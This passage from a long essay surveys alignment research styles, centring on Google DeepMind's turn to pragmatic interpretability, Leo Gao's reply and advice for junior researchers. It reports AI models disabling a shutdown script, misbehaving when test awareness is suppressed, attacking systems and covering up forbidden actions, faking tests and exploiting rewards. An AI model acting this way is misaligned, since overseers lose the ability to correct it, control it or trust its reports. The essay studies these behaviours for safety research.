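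Some of the effect may come from other benefits of an appointment, such as money, prestige and better students. HHMI also changes the length of funding, the freedom to switch and the quality of feedback at once, so the comparison can't show which matters most.

The study is good evidence for patience and flexibility, which researchers who work backward from a goal need as much as anyone. It doesn't show that idea-driven research is better, even though NIH funds a specific project and HHMI funds the person. Capecchi had a very specific goal and needed freedom to pursue it. NIH mostly fixes the experiments in advance, whereas HHMI's rules let a scientist keep the goal and change the approach. Schulman made that kind of change when he gave up on Q-learning but still wanted the robot to run.

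### What scientists do with a new AI tool

The newest studies are more relevant to idea-driven research because they look at what scientists do when a powerful technique becomes available. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations.

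As a group, though, the AI papers covered slightly less ground. Hao and colleagues had a language model turn each paper's title and summary into a point in a space where similar papers lie close together. For a sample of papers p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub> with average position c, they measured breadth as the distance from c to the furthest paper:

breadth = max ‖p<sub>i</sub> − c‖.

The typical breadth was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. One unusual paper can determine a sample's breadth, but a second measure found that AI papers were also less evenly spread over topics. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with each other.

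Hao and colleagues found that AI papers clustered where data were plentiful, which suggests that researchers apply AI to problems it already suits. They can't be sure that AI caused the narrowing, and the 4.63% difference is small. They also excluded computer science and mathematics, so the closest evidence on machine learning is still the preprint by Beichen Lu and colleagues on how breakthroughs may narrow the range of ideas.

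AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a cleaner test because most biologists got it at about the same time. Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and working out one shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of AlphaFold2's predictions. Three teams have since studied what biologists did next and reached conflicting conclusions.

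*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compares proteins that AlphaFold2 predicted well with proteins that it predicted badly. For a protein with a fully usable prediction, it estimates that the number of shapes solved by experiment rose by 41% and follow-up work on proteins already solved rose by 64%. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not rise, and the newly solved proteins tended to be close relatives of known ones.

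Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, instead followed 245,396 experimentally determined protein shapes over time. They found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2's release, especially among studies that cited it. Like any comparison over time, this one can't easily separate the effect of the release from other changes in biology after 2021. But Mohnen and Gans's method would miss a change that affected well-predicted and badly predicted proteins equally.

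Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, looked at papers that use a protein's shape to study what it does. Basic research on proteins whose shape was previously unknown rose by 15–40% compared with research on proteins whose shape was already known. They saw no such shift in early drug development, although they describe those results as noisy.

Researchers who determine protein structures and those who use them may have reacted differently. A good prediction makes it easier for a structural biologist to study a familiar protein in more detail, but it can let a disease researcher study an unfamiliar protein that had been out of reach. Similarly, a student with a new sparse autoencoder can most easily apply it to the models and behaviours that everybody already studies, but it may help most with a problem that somebody had given up on for lack of such a tool.

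### How far biomedicine resembles a young field

Nearly all of these results come from biomedicine, which has a huge stock of accepted findings. The chemistry network contained 181,078 chemicals by 2008. Alignment has no comparable stock, which weakens the case for applying the advice to take more risks there. Rzhetsky told UChicago Medicine that concentrating on a small part of the network works in new fields, where many experiments have a good chance of finding something. The warning against this applies to established fields, where people have already tried the easy experiments. It may also apply to the older parts of alignment, such as making image classifiers resist attacks.

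Biologists also have better ways of telling when they have found something. A chemist can usually measure whether a molecule binds to a protein, and another laboratory can repeat the measurement. Someone who thinks they have extracted a model's hidden knowledge may have no known answer to check the result against. Experiments in such a field could often appear to succeed because the tests are too easy.

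Repeating earlier work may be worth more in a young field that studies AI than in biochemistry. A protein described in 1985 is the same today, so a second paper on it may add little. But a result about one language model may not hold for the next, so someone has to check. That check would be a repeat by Foster and colleagues' definitions, although it could be the most informative experiment available.

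Li and colleagues followed some grants for 25 years and found that basic research took longer to contribute to drugs, though it did equally well in the end. That eventual success offers little reassurance to a researcher who expects dangerous AI within five years.

The HHMI results probably carry over best, because they concern how scientists respond to being allowed to fail, which seems less likely to depend on the field. But HHMI chose people who had already shown that they could run a laboratory and pick good problems. Five years of freedom might not have the same effect on people who have not yet done either.

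## Which style suits alignment research: the dispute in interpretability

Alignment researchers worry most about systems that nobody has built yet, which makes it harder to start from a goal because there may be nothing to experiment on. For years, people predicted that models would act differently when they detected a test, but according to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, models before 2025 had done little more than occasionally remark that a text looked like a test. Someone who explored each new model as it came out was well placed to notice when that changed, although it helped to know what to look for.

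Alignment researchers also agree on few of the sub-problems that need solving, whereas it is obvious that a robot must stay upright before it can run. Each step they reason backward from the end goal adds another chance of picking a requirement that turns out not to matter. This is a reason to explore a setting that looks useful from several points of view.

Starting from a goal works better when success is hard to measure. A neural network contains so much structure that a curious researcher can keep finding interesting things in it without learning whether any of them matter, and a goal with a test gives the researcher a reason to stop. Another reason to start from a goal is that time may be short. The Google DeepMind team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and especially values work that pays off within two to five, because it thinks AGI could plausibly arrive that soon.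 It would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, since it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps.

Interpretability is the best-documented case of researchers weighing these considerations, because a well-known team changed direction and explained why. One commenter thanked the team, writing that "most people pivot quietly".

### A change of course at Google DeepMind

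Google DeepMind's interpretability team once aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It wanted to work out what each part of a network does from the numbers learned in training, much as a programmer can work out what each part of a program does without seeing the original code. On 1 December 2025, the team announced that over the previous year it had turned instead to problems that people must solve for AGI to go well. It calls this approach pragmatic interpretability.

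One reason was that models now showed hints of scheming and sometimes exploited flaws in their training rewards, so researchers could study behaviour that had previously been hypothetical. Another was disappointment with interpretability techniques, most of which worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act in complicated environments. Also, when a researcher disables one component of a network to find out what it does, other components may take over its function, which makes it look less important than it was.

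The team doesn't want everyone to stop trying to reverse-engineer networks. It calls reverse-engineering one bet among several and says it's hard to tell whether too many people are making that bet.

### North Stars and proxy tasks

The new approach puts a North Star and a proxy task between the end goal and the daily work. A North Star is an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well if somebody reached it. A proxy task is something researchers can try on today's models to see whether they are getting closer to the North Star.

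One end goal can lead to several North Stars. Someone who wants to catch an AI that is scheming against its developers could aim to identify hidden goals in future systems, and practise on a model that colleagues have secretly given a goal. Or they could aim to detect deception, and practise on real cases in which a model lied, for example about having faked a test. Work on deception needs more preparation, because the researcher must first find such cases and establish that they are lies.

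Google DeepMind's test of a good proxy task is whether success on it would make you believe you had made progress toward the North Star. A researcher can estimate this with probabilities. Suppose the student thinks a method has a 20% chance of removing test awareness from future models. A method that would work passes the proxy task 90% of the time, and one that wouldn't passes 30% of the time. A pass then raises the student's estimate from 20% to 43%. If methods that wouldn't work passed 80% of the time, a pass would raise it only to 22%, and the student should look for a harder task.

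A proxy task can be a benchmark or a prediction that might turn out false, such as that a particular small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving the user. The team wants the prediction to be about something other than the interpretability tool. A steering vector that changes how often the model blackmails someone is stronger evidence than a sparse autoencoder component that appears to represent test awareness.

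Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang did a project of this kind under the team's supervision. Their North Star was to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. For the proxy task, they put such a cue in every training example and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. They tried several methods and datasets without success before finding a method that worked by suppressing the parts of the model's internal activity that corresponded to unwanted concepts.

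### What the team learned from sparse autoencoders

The old programme also had a guiding goal, which the team says was reverse-engineering. The team hoped this would eventually help AGI go well, but in practice it focused on understanding networks more deeply in general.

Sparse autoencoders were a step toward that. The team spent much of 2024 on them, hoping they would give a readable description of any activity inside a model, which would have made many other problems easier. It judged them by sparsity, which is how few components are active at once, and by approximation error, which is how much the description leaves out. Sparsity mattered because a person can read a short list of components more easily than a long one.

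To measure the error, researchers can replace the model's real activity at some point with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, then check how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. If L stands for the model's prediction error, the share of performance that the reconstruction preserves is

(L<sub>removed</sub> − L<sub>reconstructed</sub>) / (L<sub>removed</sub> − L<sub>original</sub>).

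Suppose the prediction error is normally 3.0, rises to 8.0 when researchers remove the activity, and is 3.2 when they replace it with the reconstruction. The autoencoder has preserved 4.8 / 5.0, or 96%. A better one, with an error of 3.1, preserves 98%.

The team found designs that reduced the error at a given level of sparsity, and showed that the technique still worked on frontier models. But it could not say what these improvements would let anyone do. The missing 2% might be details of grammar, or might include whatever makes the model lie in one reply out of a thousand. The team says that in the first six months after an influential Anthropic paper on the technique, it learned little about whether sparse autoencoders could provide the readable description it wanted.

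The team learned far more from tasks on which the technique could fail, such as building the detectors, which mostly did worse on unfamiliar data than it had predicted. Detecting personal information was a partial exception, though the autoencoders still lost on English-only data. They were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, including a goal that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. The team concluded that autoencoders are useful for suggesting hypotheses, but that a researcher who already knows what to study will do better by building a dataset. It cut back its work on them because it thought the field was investing more in them than their usefulness justified.

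So the team had worked backward from a safe outcome to understanding networks, then to readable descriptions, and finally to a smaller approximation error. Each step sounds reasonable, but the team was measuring only the error. Although the team was goal-driven, it still spent months on improvements of unclear value, because the goal that guided its daily work no longer matched the one that mattered.

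The commenter who had thanked the team for not pivoting quietly also thought this outcome was entirely foreseeable. The commenter had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, and blamed the outcome on a tendency to worship geniuses. That criticism may be too harsh, since sparse autoencoders were worth trying and six months is a short time to judge a way of understanding neural networks. The team itself complains only that it could have learned the same things sooner. The student with the new sparse autoencoder could avoid that mistake by using it to look for a goal that a colleague has hidden in a small model, instead of reporting that it has a lower error than the old version.

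### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a single pair of prompts

Nanda begins his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, its misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. The steering vector that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did not beat it, although a year earlier the Google DeepMind team would have predicted that autoencoders would make this kind of steering easier.

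Writing better data, which can often fix a faulty test, is difficult here because the model can recognise text written by a language model. This rules out most easy ways of producing realistic tests. Steering avoids the problem by changing how the model interprets the test. The team therefore thinks interpretability researchers were the right people for the project, even though its main result was an application rather than an explanation.

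The 8% figure is less certain than it looks next to 0%. The steering vector might have contained something related to misbehaviour itself, so subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened but considers it an important possibility to check. One way is to subtract unrelated vectors of the same size. If those also produced 8%, the result would not be evidence about test awareness. The true figure could also be higher, because the researchers only partly suppressed the awareness and some misbehaviour may have stayed hidden.

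The case is good evidence for testing ideas on tasks that matter, but weaker evidence for starting from such tasks, because the work at Anthropic began with curiosity about what steering would do. The team says its views come from many projects and that this was an unusually clear example.

### Gemini and the shutdown script

The team's other main case needed no special tools. A model works at a command line on a series of maths problems, and runs a command to get each new one. Partway through, it learns that running the command again will shut it down before it has finished. The shutdown depends on a script that the model can disable, and models sometimes do, even when their instructions include "please let us shut you down".

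The team wanted to know whether such behaviour is really misaligned or has a harmless explanation. Looking inside Gemini 2.5 Pro would have taken a lot of work, so they began by reading its written reasoning. Gemini appeared confused. It could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes prioritised the problems. When the team changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied, and the team ended the investigation.

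If Gemini had been trying to preserve itself, a clearer instruction should not have been enough to stop it every time, at least in a test this simple. But the explanation may not apply to other models. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The Google DeepMind team could not look inside those models, but it suspects that a model specialised for coding may treat a shutdown script as another puzzle to solve.

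The investigation also assumed that Gemini's written reasoning was a fair account of why it acted, an assumption that was easier to make in 2025. Lindsey points to an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and has a similar concern about Claude Mythos 5.2. Reading the reasoning is still the quickest first step, but researchers now have more reason to check what they find against the model's internal activity.

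### Leo Gao's case for full understanding

Four days after the announcement, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the more ambitious goal in a personal reply. Gao compared practical methods to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each run reveals a small fact, and the facts may add up to a misleading picture. The ambitious goal is more like a proper debugger, which shows the programmer every step and exposes mistaken assumptions they didn't know they were making. Seeing every step matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming.

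Gao also argues that the systems of most concern do not exist yet and will probably look very different from today's models, so a method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. Someone who understands why a method works has a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

Some new evidence supported the reply. In 2022, researchers traced the circuit, or part of the network, that a small language model uses to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". The circuit contained over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500 in total, and the explanation left out the network's other main type of component. Gao's team trained new models in which most of the connections were zero, and could explain behaviours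 of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

Gao's team also tested its circuits more strictly. To check a circuit, researchers replace all activity outside it with average activity and see whether the model can still do the task. If they average over sentences that all contain two names, the average may still carry the information that there are two names, which helps the circuit. Gao's team removed this help by averaging over the full range of the model's training text.

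The comparison makes the new work look somewhat better than it is, since a model built to be simple should be easier to explain than one that wasn't. Gao acknowledges the difference but guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models. The next target might be a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Gao admits that fully understanding neural networks might be impossible.

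A commenter asked what full understanding would mean. No person could answer every question about a large model from memory, because the model has absorbed more detail about the world than a person can remember. Someone with unlimited time for each question would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network makes the answer wrong. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic if researchers settle for good evidence short of proof. Still, the commenter liked most of the projects on Gao's side and wanted them to continue.

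This is a strong objection to the word "fully", but a weaker one to the plan for GPT-1, which is specific enough for other people to check. A bigger problem for the plan is GPT-1's size. GPT-1 has about 117 million parameters, and in January 2026 there were still enough uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters to make a published collection.

Gao and the Google DeepMind team agree that researchers need feedback, but disagree mainly about what to measure. Gao wants to measure whether an explanation is simple and true of the network. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers use weaker ones for now and have plenty of room to improve. The Google DeepMind team would judge ambitious work by what people can do with it. Gao's measures improve on approximation error, because a circuit that fails its test is missing something the behaviour depends on.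 But a researcher could spend years scoring well on them by explaining behaviours nobody worries about, without making any model safer.

How long a project takes matters too. Another of Gao's readers suggested that an ambitious project is promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Suppose an ambitious project takes ten years and a practical one takes two, and they are worth 100 and 30 respectively if they finish before dangerous AI arrives. If there is an 80% chance that dangerous AI is at least two years away and a 20% chance that it is at least ten, the practical project has an expected value of 24 and the ambitious one 20. If AI agents could cut the ten years to four, and there is a 60% chance of having four years, the ambitious project's expected value rises to 60. The agents might also bring dangerous AI closer, but the ambitious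 project would stay ahead unless the chance of having four years fell below 24%.

People who value understanding equally could still choose different research styles because they disagree about how much of the work AI will be able to do.

### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

Proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that once people aim at a measure, it tends to stop measuring what they care about. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model with an explicit thought such as "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could stop tracking the North Star, and to change the proxy when that happens. A reader who reviewed the approach in April 2026 agreed with most of it, but complained that the team never explains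 how a researcher would notice that the proxy had stopped working.

Work on making models forget dangerous knowledge shows how this can happen. The North Star is a model that no longer has the knowledge, and the usual proxy task is to lower its score on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked at individual neurons in models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the facts instead of removing them. The scores had fallen, but someone who found the right trigger might be able to get the facts back.

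Shone and Dunlap found this by looking inside the models, which suggests one answer to the reviewer's question. A researcher can check a proxy against a kind of evidence it doesn't measure. If the proxy measures a model's answers, the researcher could check it against the model's internal activity, and vice versa.

Tasks can also be easier than the situations they stand for. Anthropic ran a blind auditing game in which one team trained a model with a known defect and four others investigated it. The Google DeepMind team uses this game as an example of a proxy task about understanding. But the investigators also received a sample of the training data, and a small part of it was obviously suspicious. Some solutions amounted to a clever search for the suspicious documents, an approach that might not work on a model whose goals came from somewhere less obvious.

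A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that researchers should deliberately make such tasks more like the future. Today, a good way to get a secret out of a model is to write the beginning of its answer, such as "My secret is", and let it continue. The commenter expected smarter models to recognize this trick, and suggested teaching a current model about it before testing methods on that model. A reply from the team's side welcomed artificial models for testing a specific behavior expected of future models, but preferred real ones for open-ended exploration. The student's project on test detection could use both Sonnet 4.5, which detected tests without anyone training it to, and a model the student has trained to detect them, which would at least provide a known answer.

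### What the two programmes produced in 2026

Both programmes mattered to Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to break networks into readable parts and explain how the parts work together. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that doesn't appear in models' reasoning and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

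Google DeepMind took the same direction a year earlier, but this is not quite independent support, because Lindsey had commented on drafts of both that team's post and Gao's reply. The Google DeepMind team was disappointed with reverse-engineering, whereas Lindsey emphasises the demand for interpretability. Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators needed to know what the models were thinking at the time. As written reasoning becomes less informative, this need is a reason to develop better tools for looking inside models, and not only to use the simplest ones available.

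*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the most useful new tool for this. The tool uses two copies of a language model. One is trained to turn a piece of internal activity into a written description, and the other is trained to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain the information needed to rebuild the activity.

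The researchers were therefore reducing a reconstruction error, much as the Google DeepMind team had in 2024, but they also checked whether the descriptions were useful. The descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. AI agents with the tool did better than other methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed without the model's training data, so they were not just searching for suspicious documents. The training doesn't require descriptions to be true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings by other methods.

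This result supports each side of the 2025 dispute only in part. It met the Google DeepMind team's demand for success on real tasks, but with a method far more complicated than a steering vector. It also gives a readable account of what a model represents at one moment, as people had hoped sparse autoencoders would, but it doesn't explain how the model calculates anything.

Sparse autoencoders stayed in use as well. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call them a valuable tool for describing safety-relevant behaviour, but note that investigators struggle with the volume of results. A reply of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) with 50 active components per token produces 50,000 results. Their version averages the activity over the whole reply, which would reduce that to 50. A language model judge preferred the averaged description of a reply 77% of the time. But it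 picked the right reply out of ten only 74% of the time from that description, compared with 95% from the ordinary version's, which often includes specific phrases from the text. An investigator could reasonably start with the averaged version and use the detailed one for replies that look suspicious.

Simple methods had some success too. Shone and Dunlap found that steering models with single neurons, which needs no extra training, worked about as well as trained methods. Single neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but generally better than searching for keywords or similar passages.

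Basic research also supplied some of the practical tools. Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude has a kind of mental workspace, which holds thoughts that do not appear in its output. To study it, they developed the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens, mainly by discarding noisy data, so that it more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Within a year of the original lens's development, Shone and Dunlap used its readouts to help choose the neurons for their safety tests, which looked for knowledge that other models only appeared to have forgotten.

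## What a junior alignment researcher should start from

The interpretability researchers in that dispute had years of their own results to learn from when they changed direction, which someone choosing a first project doesn't have. The advice beginners get also seems contradictory. Schulman recommends starting from a goal. Perez thinks working purely forward suits juniors badly unless a mentor gives them a direction, but he has also seen many of them spend a month reading about alignment when they could have run an experiment in an hour. The Google DeepMind team warns that following one's curiosity takes more research taste than focused work does. Morris (2026), in *Zen and the Art of AI Research*, tells beginners that their exact topic doesn't matter much.

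### Advice against opposite mistakes

Some of these advisers worry about different mistakes. *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* describes two. A new researcher may read a few papers, form an ambitious plan and spend months on it before finding out that its components don't work. Or they may trust only experimental results, stop trying to explain them, and end up making small improvements to whatever is popular. According to the essay, people from alignment forums tend to make the first mistake, and people from universities and companies the second.

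Its author admits to both mistakes. As a beginner, they spent a month on tree-shaped neural networks because sentences seemed tree-shaped and they had no other ideas. They spent most of that month fixing code, when a toy task could have shown much sooner that the idea was bad. They also lost several months on a project that relied on impressive papers about Bayesian neural networks, which are meant to estimate the uncertainty in their predictions. A colleague later found that many of these methods often failed on toy problems with only four dimensions.

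Perez argues against too much planning. Alignment researchers have published so many good criticisms of each other's ideas that a junior can read for three months and conclude that nothing is worth trying. He would rather the junior try something plausible. But this advice may be less necessary now. By December 2024, the essay on touching reality no longer had its author's active recommendation, partly because alignment research had become much more experimental. A junior who can ask an AI agent to run ten experiments by the evening is probably more likely to explain too little than to plan for too long.

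Morris is thinking about what a beginner learns, so he says the topic matters little. He wants beginners to master ideas that have lasted for decades, such as policy gradients, and warns against topics that have been popular for less than six months. The Google DeepMind team sees a big advantage in being first to investigate a new behaviour properly. A junior can often follow both pieces of advice by studying a new behaviour with old methods. When the two conflict, Morris's warning deserves more weight from a junior than from Google DeepMind, because a beginner is likely to be slower than the experienced groups that rush to a popular topic.

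He is right that a two-week project can teach the same skills on almost any topic. But it would be a mistake for a junior researcher to choose a two-year project as if the topic didn't matter, because they would also be deciding which problem gets two years of work.

### Borrowing a goal

A beginner can follow Schulman's advice to start from a goal without inventing one, which removes much of the remaining conflict. His first goal came from his adviser, and he chose the running robot only after gaining some experience. He tells new researchers that there is no shame in working on other people's ideas, because ideas are easy to come by and the skill lies in choosing between them and carrying one out well.

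Perez's warning about working forward concerns juniors who have nobody to tell them whether their direction makes sense. If a mentor has already judged the direction, the junior can adopt the mentor's goal and choose the technical starting point. Suppose the mentor wants to know when a model has detected a test without saying so. One junior might start with a steering vector, another with a dataset of realistic tests, and the student with the new sparse autoencoder could start with that. Each would be working forward from a technique toward a goal the mentor had chosen by working backward.

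This division of labour makes sense because a junior can learn to run experiments much faster than they can learn to judge which problems matter. They can see an experiment fail overnight, but may need years to find out that a line of research was unimportant.

The mentor may also be wrong. Perez still sees value in working with an experienced researcher who has strong, controversial views, because the junior researcher learns one view of the field in detail. Some people who worked with Perez came to disagree with his approach to research and left for a direction that interested them more. That is a reasonable outcome after a few months on a first project, but a worse one after an entire PhD.

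One mentor's opinion of a proposal may not be very reliable either. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their preferences agreed only 53% of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68% among the preferences they felt confident about. Some had disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread the proposal.

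The same model wrote all the proposals, so they may have been more alike than real ones, which would make agreement harder. Even so, a junior researcher with a two-page plan should show it to at least two people and, if possible, get them to discuss it with each other.

### Why exploration is harder for beginners

Google DeepMind thinks Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic can reasonably spend a long time exploring because its members have unusually good taste and are among the first to look inside new frontier models, where there is a lot to find. Most junior researchers have neither advantage.

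The Google DeepMind team often recommends that early-stage researchers start with a tentative proxy task. They pick a setting that seems important, choose a provisional task in it, work on that for a few days, and then keep or change it. The team used this approach on a large set of transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning. It was unclear what the transcripts were useful for, so the team looked for strange behaviour and for signs that the model knew it was being tested. It found some of both, including a transcript in which the model wrote "My trust in reality is fading". The team says it was much less productive before it had a goal, so even experienced researchers can benefit from a provisional one.

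If several rounds of exploration produce nothing that holds up, the team suggests switching to more focused work, which builds skills that will make later exploration more productive.

### One project at a time

Perez advises most juniors against dividing their time between projects. Every project has a fixed cost, because the researcher has to read the papers, attend the meetings and remember how the code works. This cost is larger for someone new to the field. He gives rough figures for a first-time researcher:

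| Hours a week on one project | What the researcher contributes |
|---|---|
| 20 | close to nothing |
| 30 | about 10 hours of useful work |
| 60 or more | more than the extra hours alone would suggest |

If each project has a fixed overhead of 20 hours a week, a junior researcher who works 40 hours a week on one project has 20 hours left for useful work, and one who splits those 40 hours between two projects has none. Working 60 hours on one project leaves 40, but Perez thinks the benefit is greater than the extra hours alone would suggest, because the researcher has the whole code base in mind, can build on earlier experiments and gets better suggestions from colleagues.

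These numbers are impressions, not measurements, and they don't account for how 60-hour weeks affect people. But the case for working on one project doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If the fixed overhead for each project were only five hours a week, a researcher working 40 hours would still have 35 hours for useful work with one project, compared with 30 with two.

A junior who works on only one project may miss a better one. Perez's model-written evaluations, for example, grew out of a side project. He suggests that juniors explore alternatives mostly by talking to people, which takes little time. If a two-page description of another idea interests others, the junior can pause the main project for a week to test it, then decide which to continue.

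### When an agent can carry out the project

In *Advice for young researchers*, Julian Togelius (2026), who studies AI for games and creativity, reports that an AI agent can now turn a research idea into a finished paper. In his field, the result is usually solid but boring, an incremental improvement on a minor problem that would once have been a respectable first paper for a PhD student. A junior researcher therefore has less reason to choose a project just because it will reliably produce a paper.

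Togelius warns about "understanding debt", which builds up when agents do so much of a project that the researcher no longer knows what is going on. The researcher can continue anyway, but will give the agents worse instructions. Togelius has several half-finished projects that he will probably never publish because he isn't ready to do the work of understanding them. He recommends that researchers write at least the first draft of a paper themselves, and points out that they learn things by programming an algorithm that they wouldn't learn by having an agent program it.

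This supports Perez's advice even though agents can write the code for three projects at once, because the junior still has to understand all three. Isola (2026) similarly argues in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* that becoming an expert will still take about as many hours as it used to, because the limit is the human brain. But Isola also thinks AI is making important problems easier to solve. A junior could use an agent to attempt a harder question instead of answering three easy ones.

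Togelius expects technical PhDs to become more like art school, where students focus on developing their own style and their taste in questions. That would be good advice if AI agents have worse taste than people. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do by comparing agents' proposals with the research that people went on to do.

Zhong and colleagues collected the literature up to the end of 2025 on machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Agents running on six language models searched these papers and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers then compared the proposals with papers that people published in the same four areas between January and August 2026.

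To compare ideas, a language model summarised each paper and proposal under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A second model judged which headings matched. If a share p of the human papers match another human paper on some heading, a match there has weight

w = −log<sub>2</sub> p.

A heading has a weight of 1 if half the papers match on it, and 4 if only a sixteenth do. The agents therefore got more credit for matching a human paper's approach than for choosing the same common problem.

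On average, the agents reached 26% of the human level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. The human level is the score the 2026 papers get when compared with each other. Giving the agents more information about the field didn't close the gap, and neither did having them write up to 17 times as many proposals.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents are better at finding a community's directions than at turning them into concrete approaches. The breakdown by heading supports this less clearly than they suggest. The table gives the share of 2026 papers on automated research that had a match, for two models whose agents received no assigned topic:

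| Compared with | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other human papers | 19.1% | 38.3% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 7.0% | 15.0% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 2.1% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The agents rarely matched a human approach, but other people rarely did either. Llama 4 Scout did better on approaches than on problems, relative to how often people matched each other. It matched more human ideas than any other model, but expert reviewers rated its ideas lowest, so a model can match people's ideas without having good ones.

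Eleven reviewers scored 192 documents, half of them proposals from the agents and half 2026 papers, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored within about 4 points of the papers on presentation but 20 points lower on expected success. Proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest on expected success, so an unusual idea from one of these agents was more likely to be weak than to be an opportunity people had overlooked.

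This comparison favours the humans, because people seldom publish projects that fail, while nobody had tried the agents' proposals. The reviewers also identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have influenced their scores. Zhong and colleagues mostly tested small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so stronger models may do better.

Baig and colleagues also asked models to choose between pairs of safety proposals. They tested a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, which agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, give or take about 10 points. They estimate that another researcher would have agreed on 77%. These were the pairs on which researchers had the clearest preferences, so Fable 5 would probably be even less reliable for a junior researcher making a close decision.

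A junior can still ask an agent for 20 approaches to a problem and have it run quick tests of the best few. But the junior should discuss the choice with a person before spending months on one approach. When a mentor has set the goal, the approach is most of what the junior has left to decide, and they won't get better at choosing if an agent always does it for them.

### With a mentor and a set agenda

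A junior researcher whose mentor studies test awareness should accept that goal and look for the smallest part of it that could produce a result within a week. Computing a steering vector for one small model and checking it on a new kind of test would be enough. An agent can format the data and draw the graphs, but the junior researcher should write the code that computes the vector and measures its effect.

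After four weeks, the junior should ask what the mentor would do if the vector worked on the new tests, and what the mentor would do if it didn't. If the answers are the same, the junior has chosen the wrong part of the agenda, even if every experiment is going well. The junior should ask for another part before deciding that the whole agenda is wrong, because four weeks is too short to judge it.

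### With a mentor and a free choice

A junior researcher could write half a page on each of three ideas and ask their mentor and one other researcher to discuss the ideas together. The mentor can at least say which settings seem important, and the junior researcher can choose a tentative proxy task in one of those settings. For example, they could read transcripts of a coding model at work and look for cases where it reports running a test that it never ran. The proxy task might then be to predict which instructions make these false reports more common.

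By the end of the third week, at least one such prediction should have come true on transcripts that the junior hadn't read when making it. If none has, they can set one more short deadline. If they miss that too, they should take a specific goal from the mentor.

It is a bad sign if a junior researcher changes the task whenever the results are disappointing, because then no result can count against the idea. Writing down each prediction before checking it makes the habit easier to notice.

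### Working alone

Someone without a mentor can borrow a goal from a published paper, preferably a goal with a known answer. Schulman recommends that beginners spend a lot of time reimplementing published methods, because comparing their results with the published ones gives them feedback much faster than original research does. The secret-keeping models are a good source of such goals.

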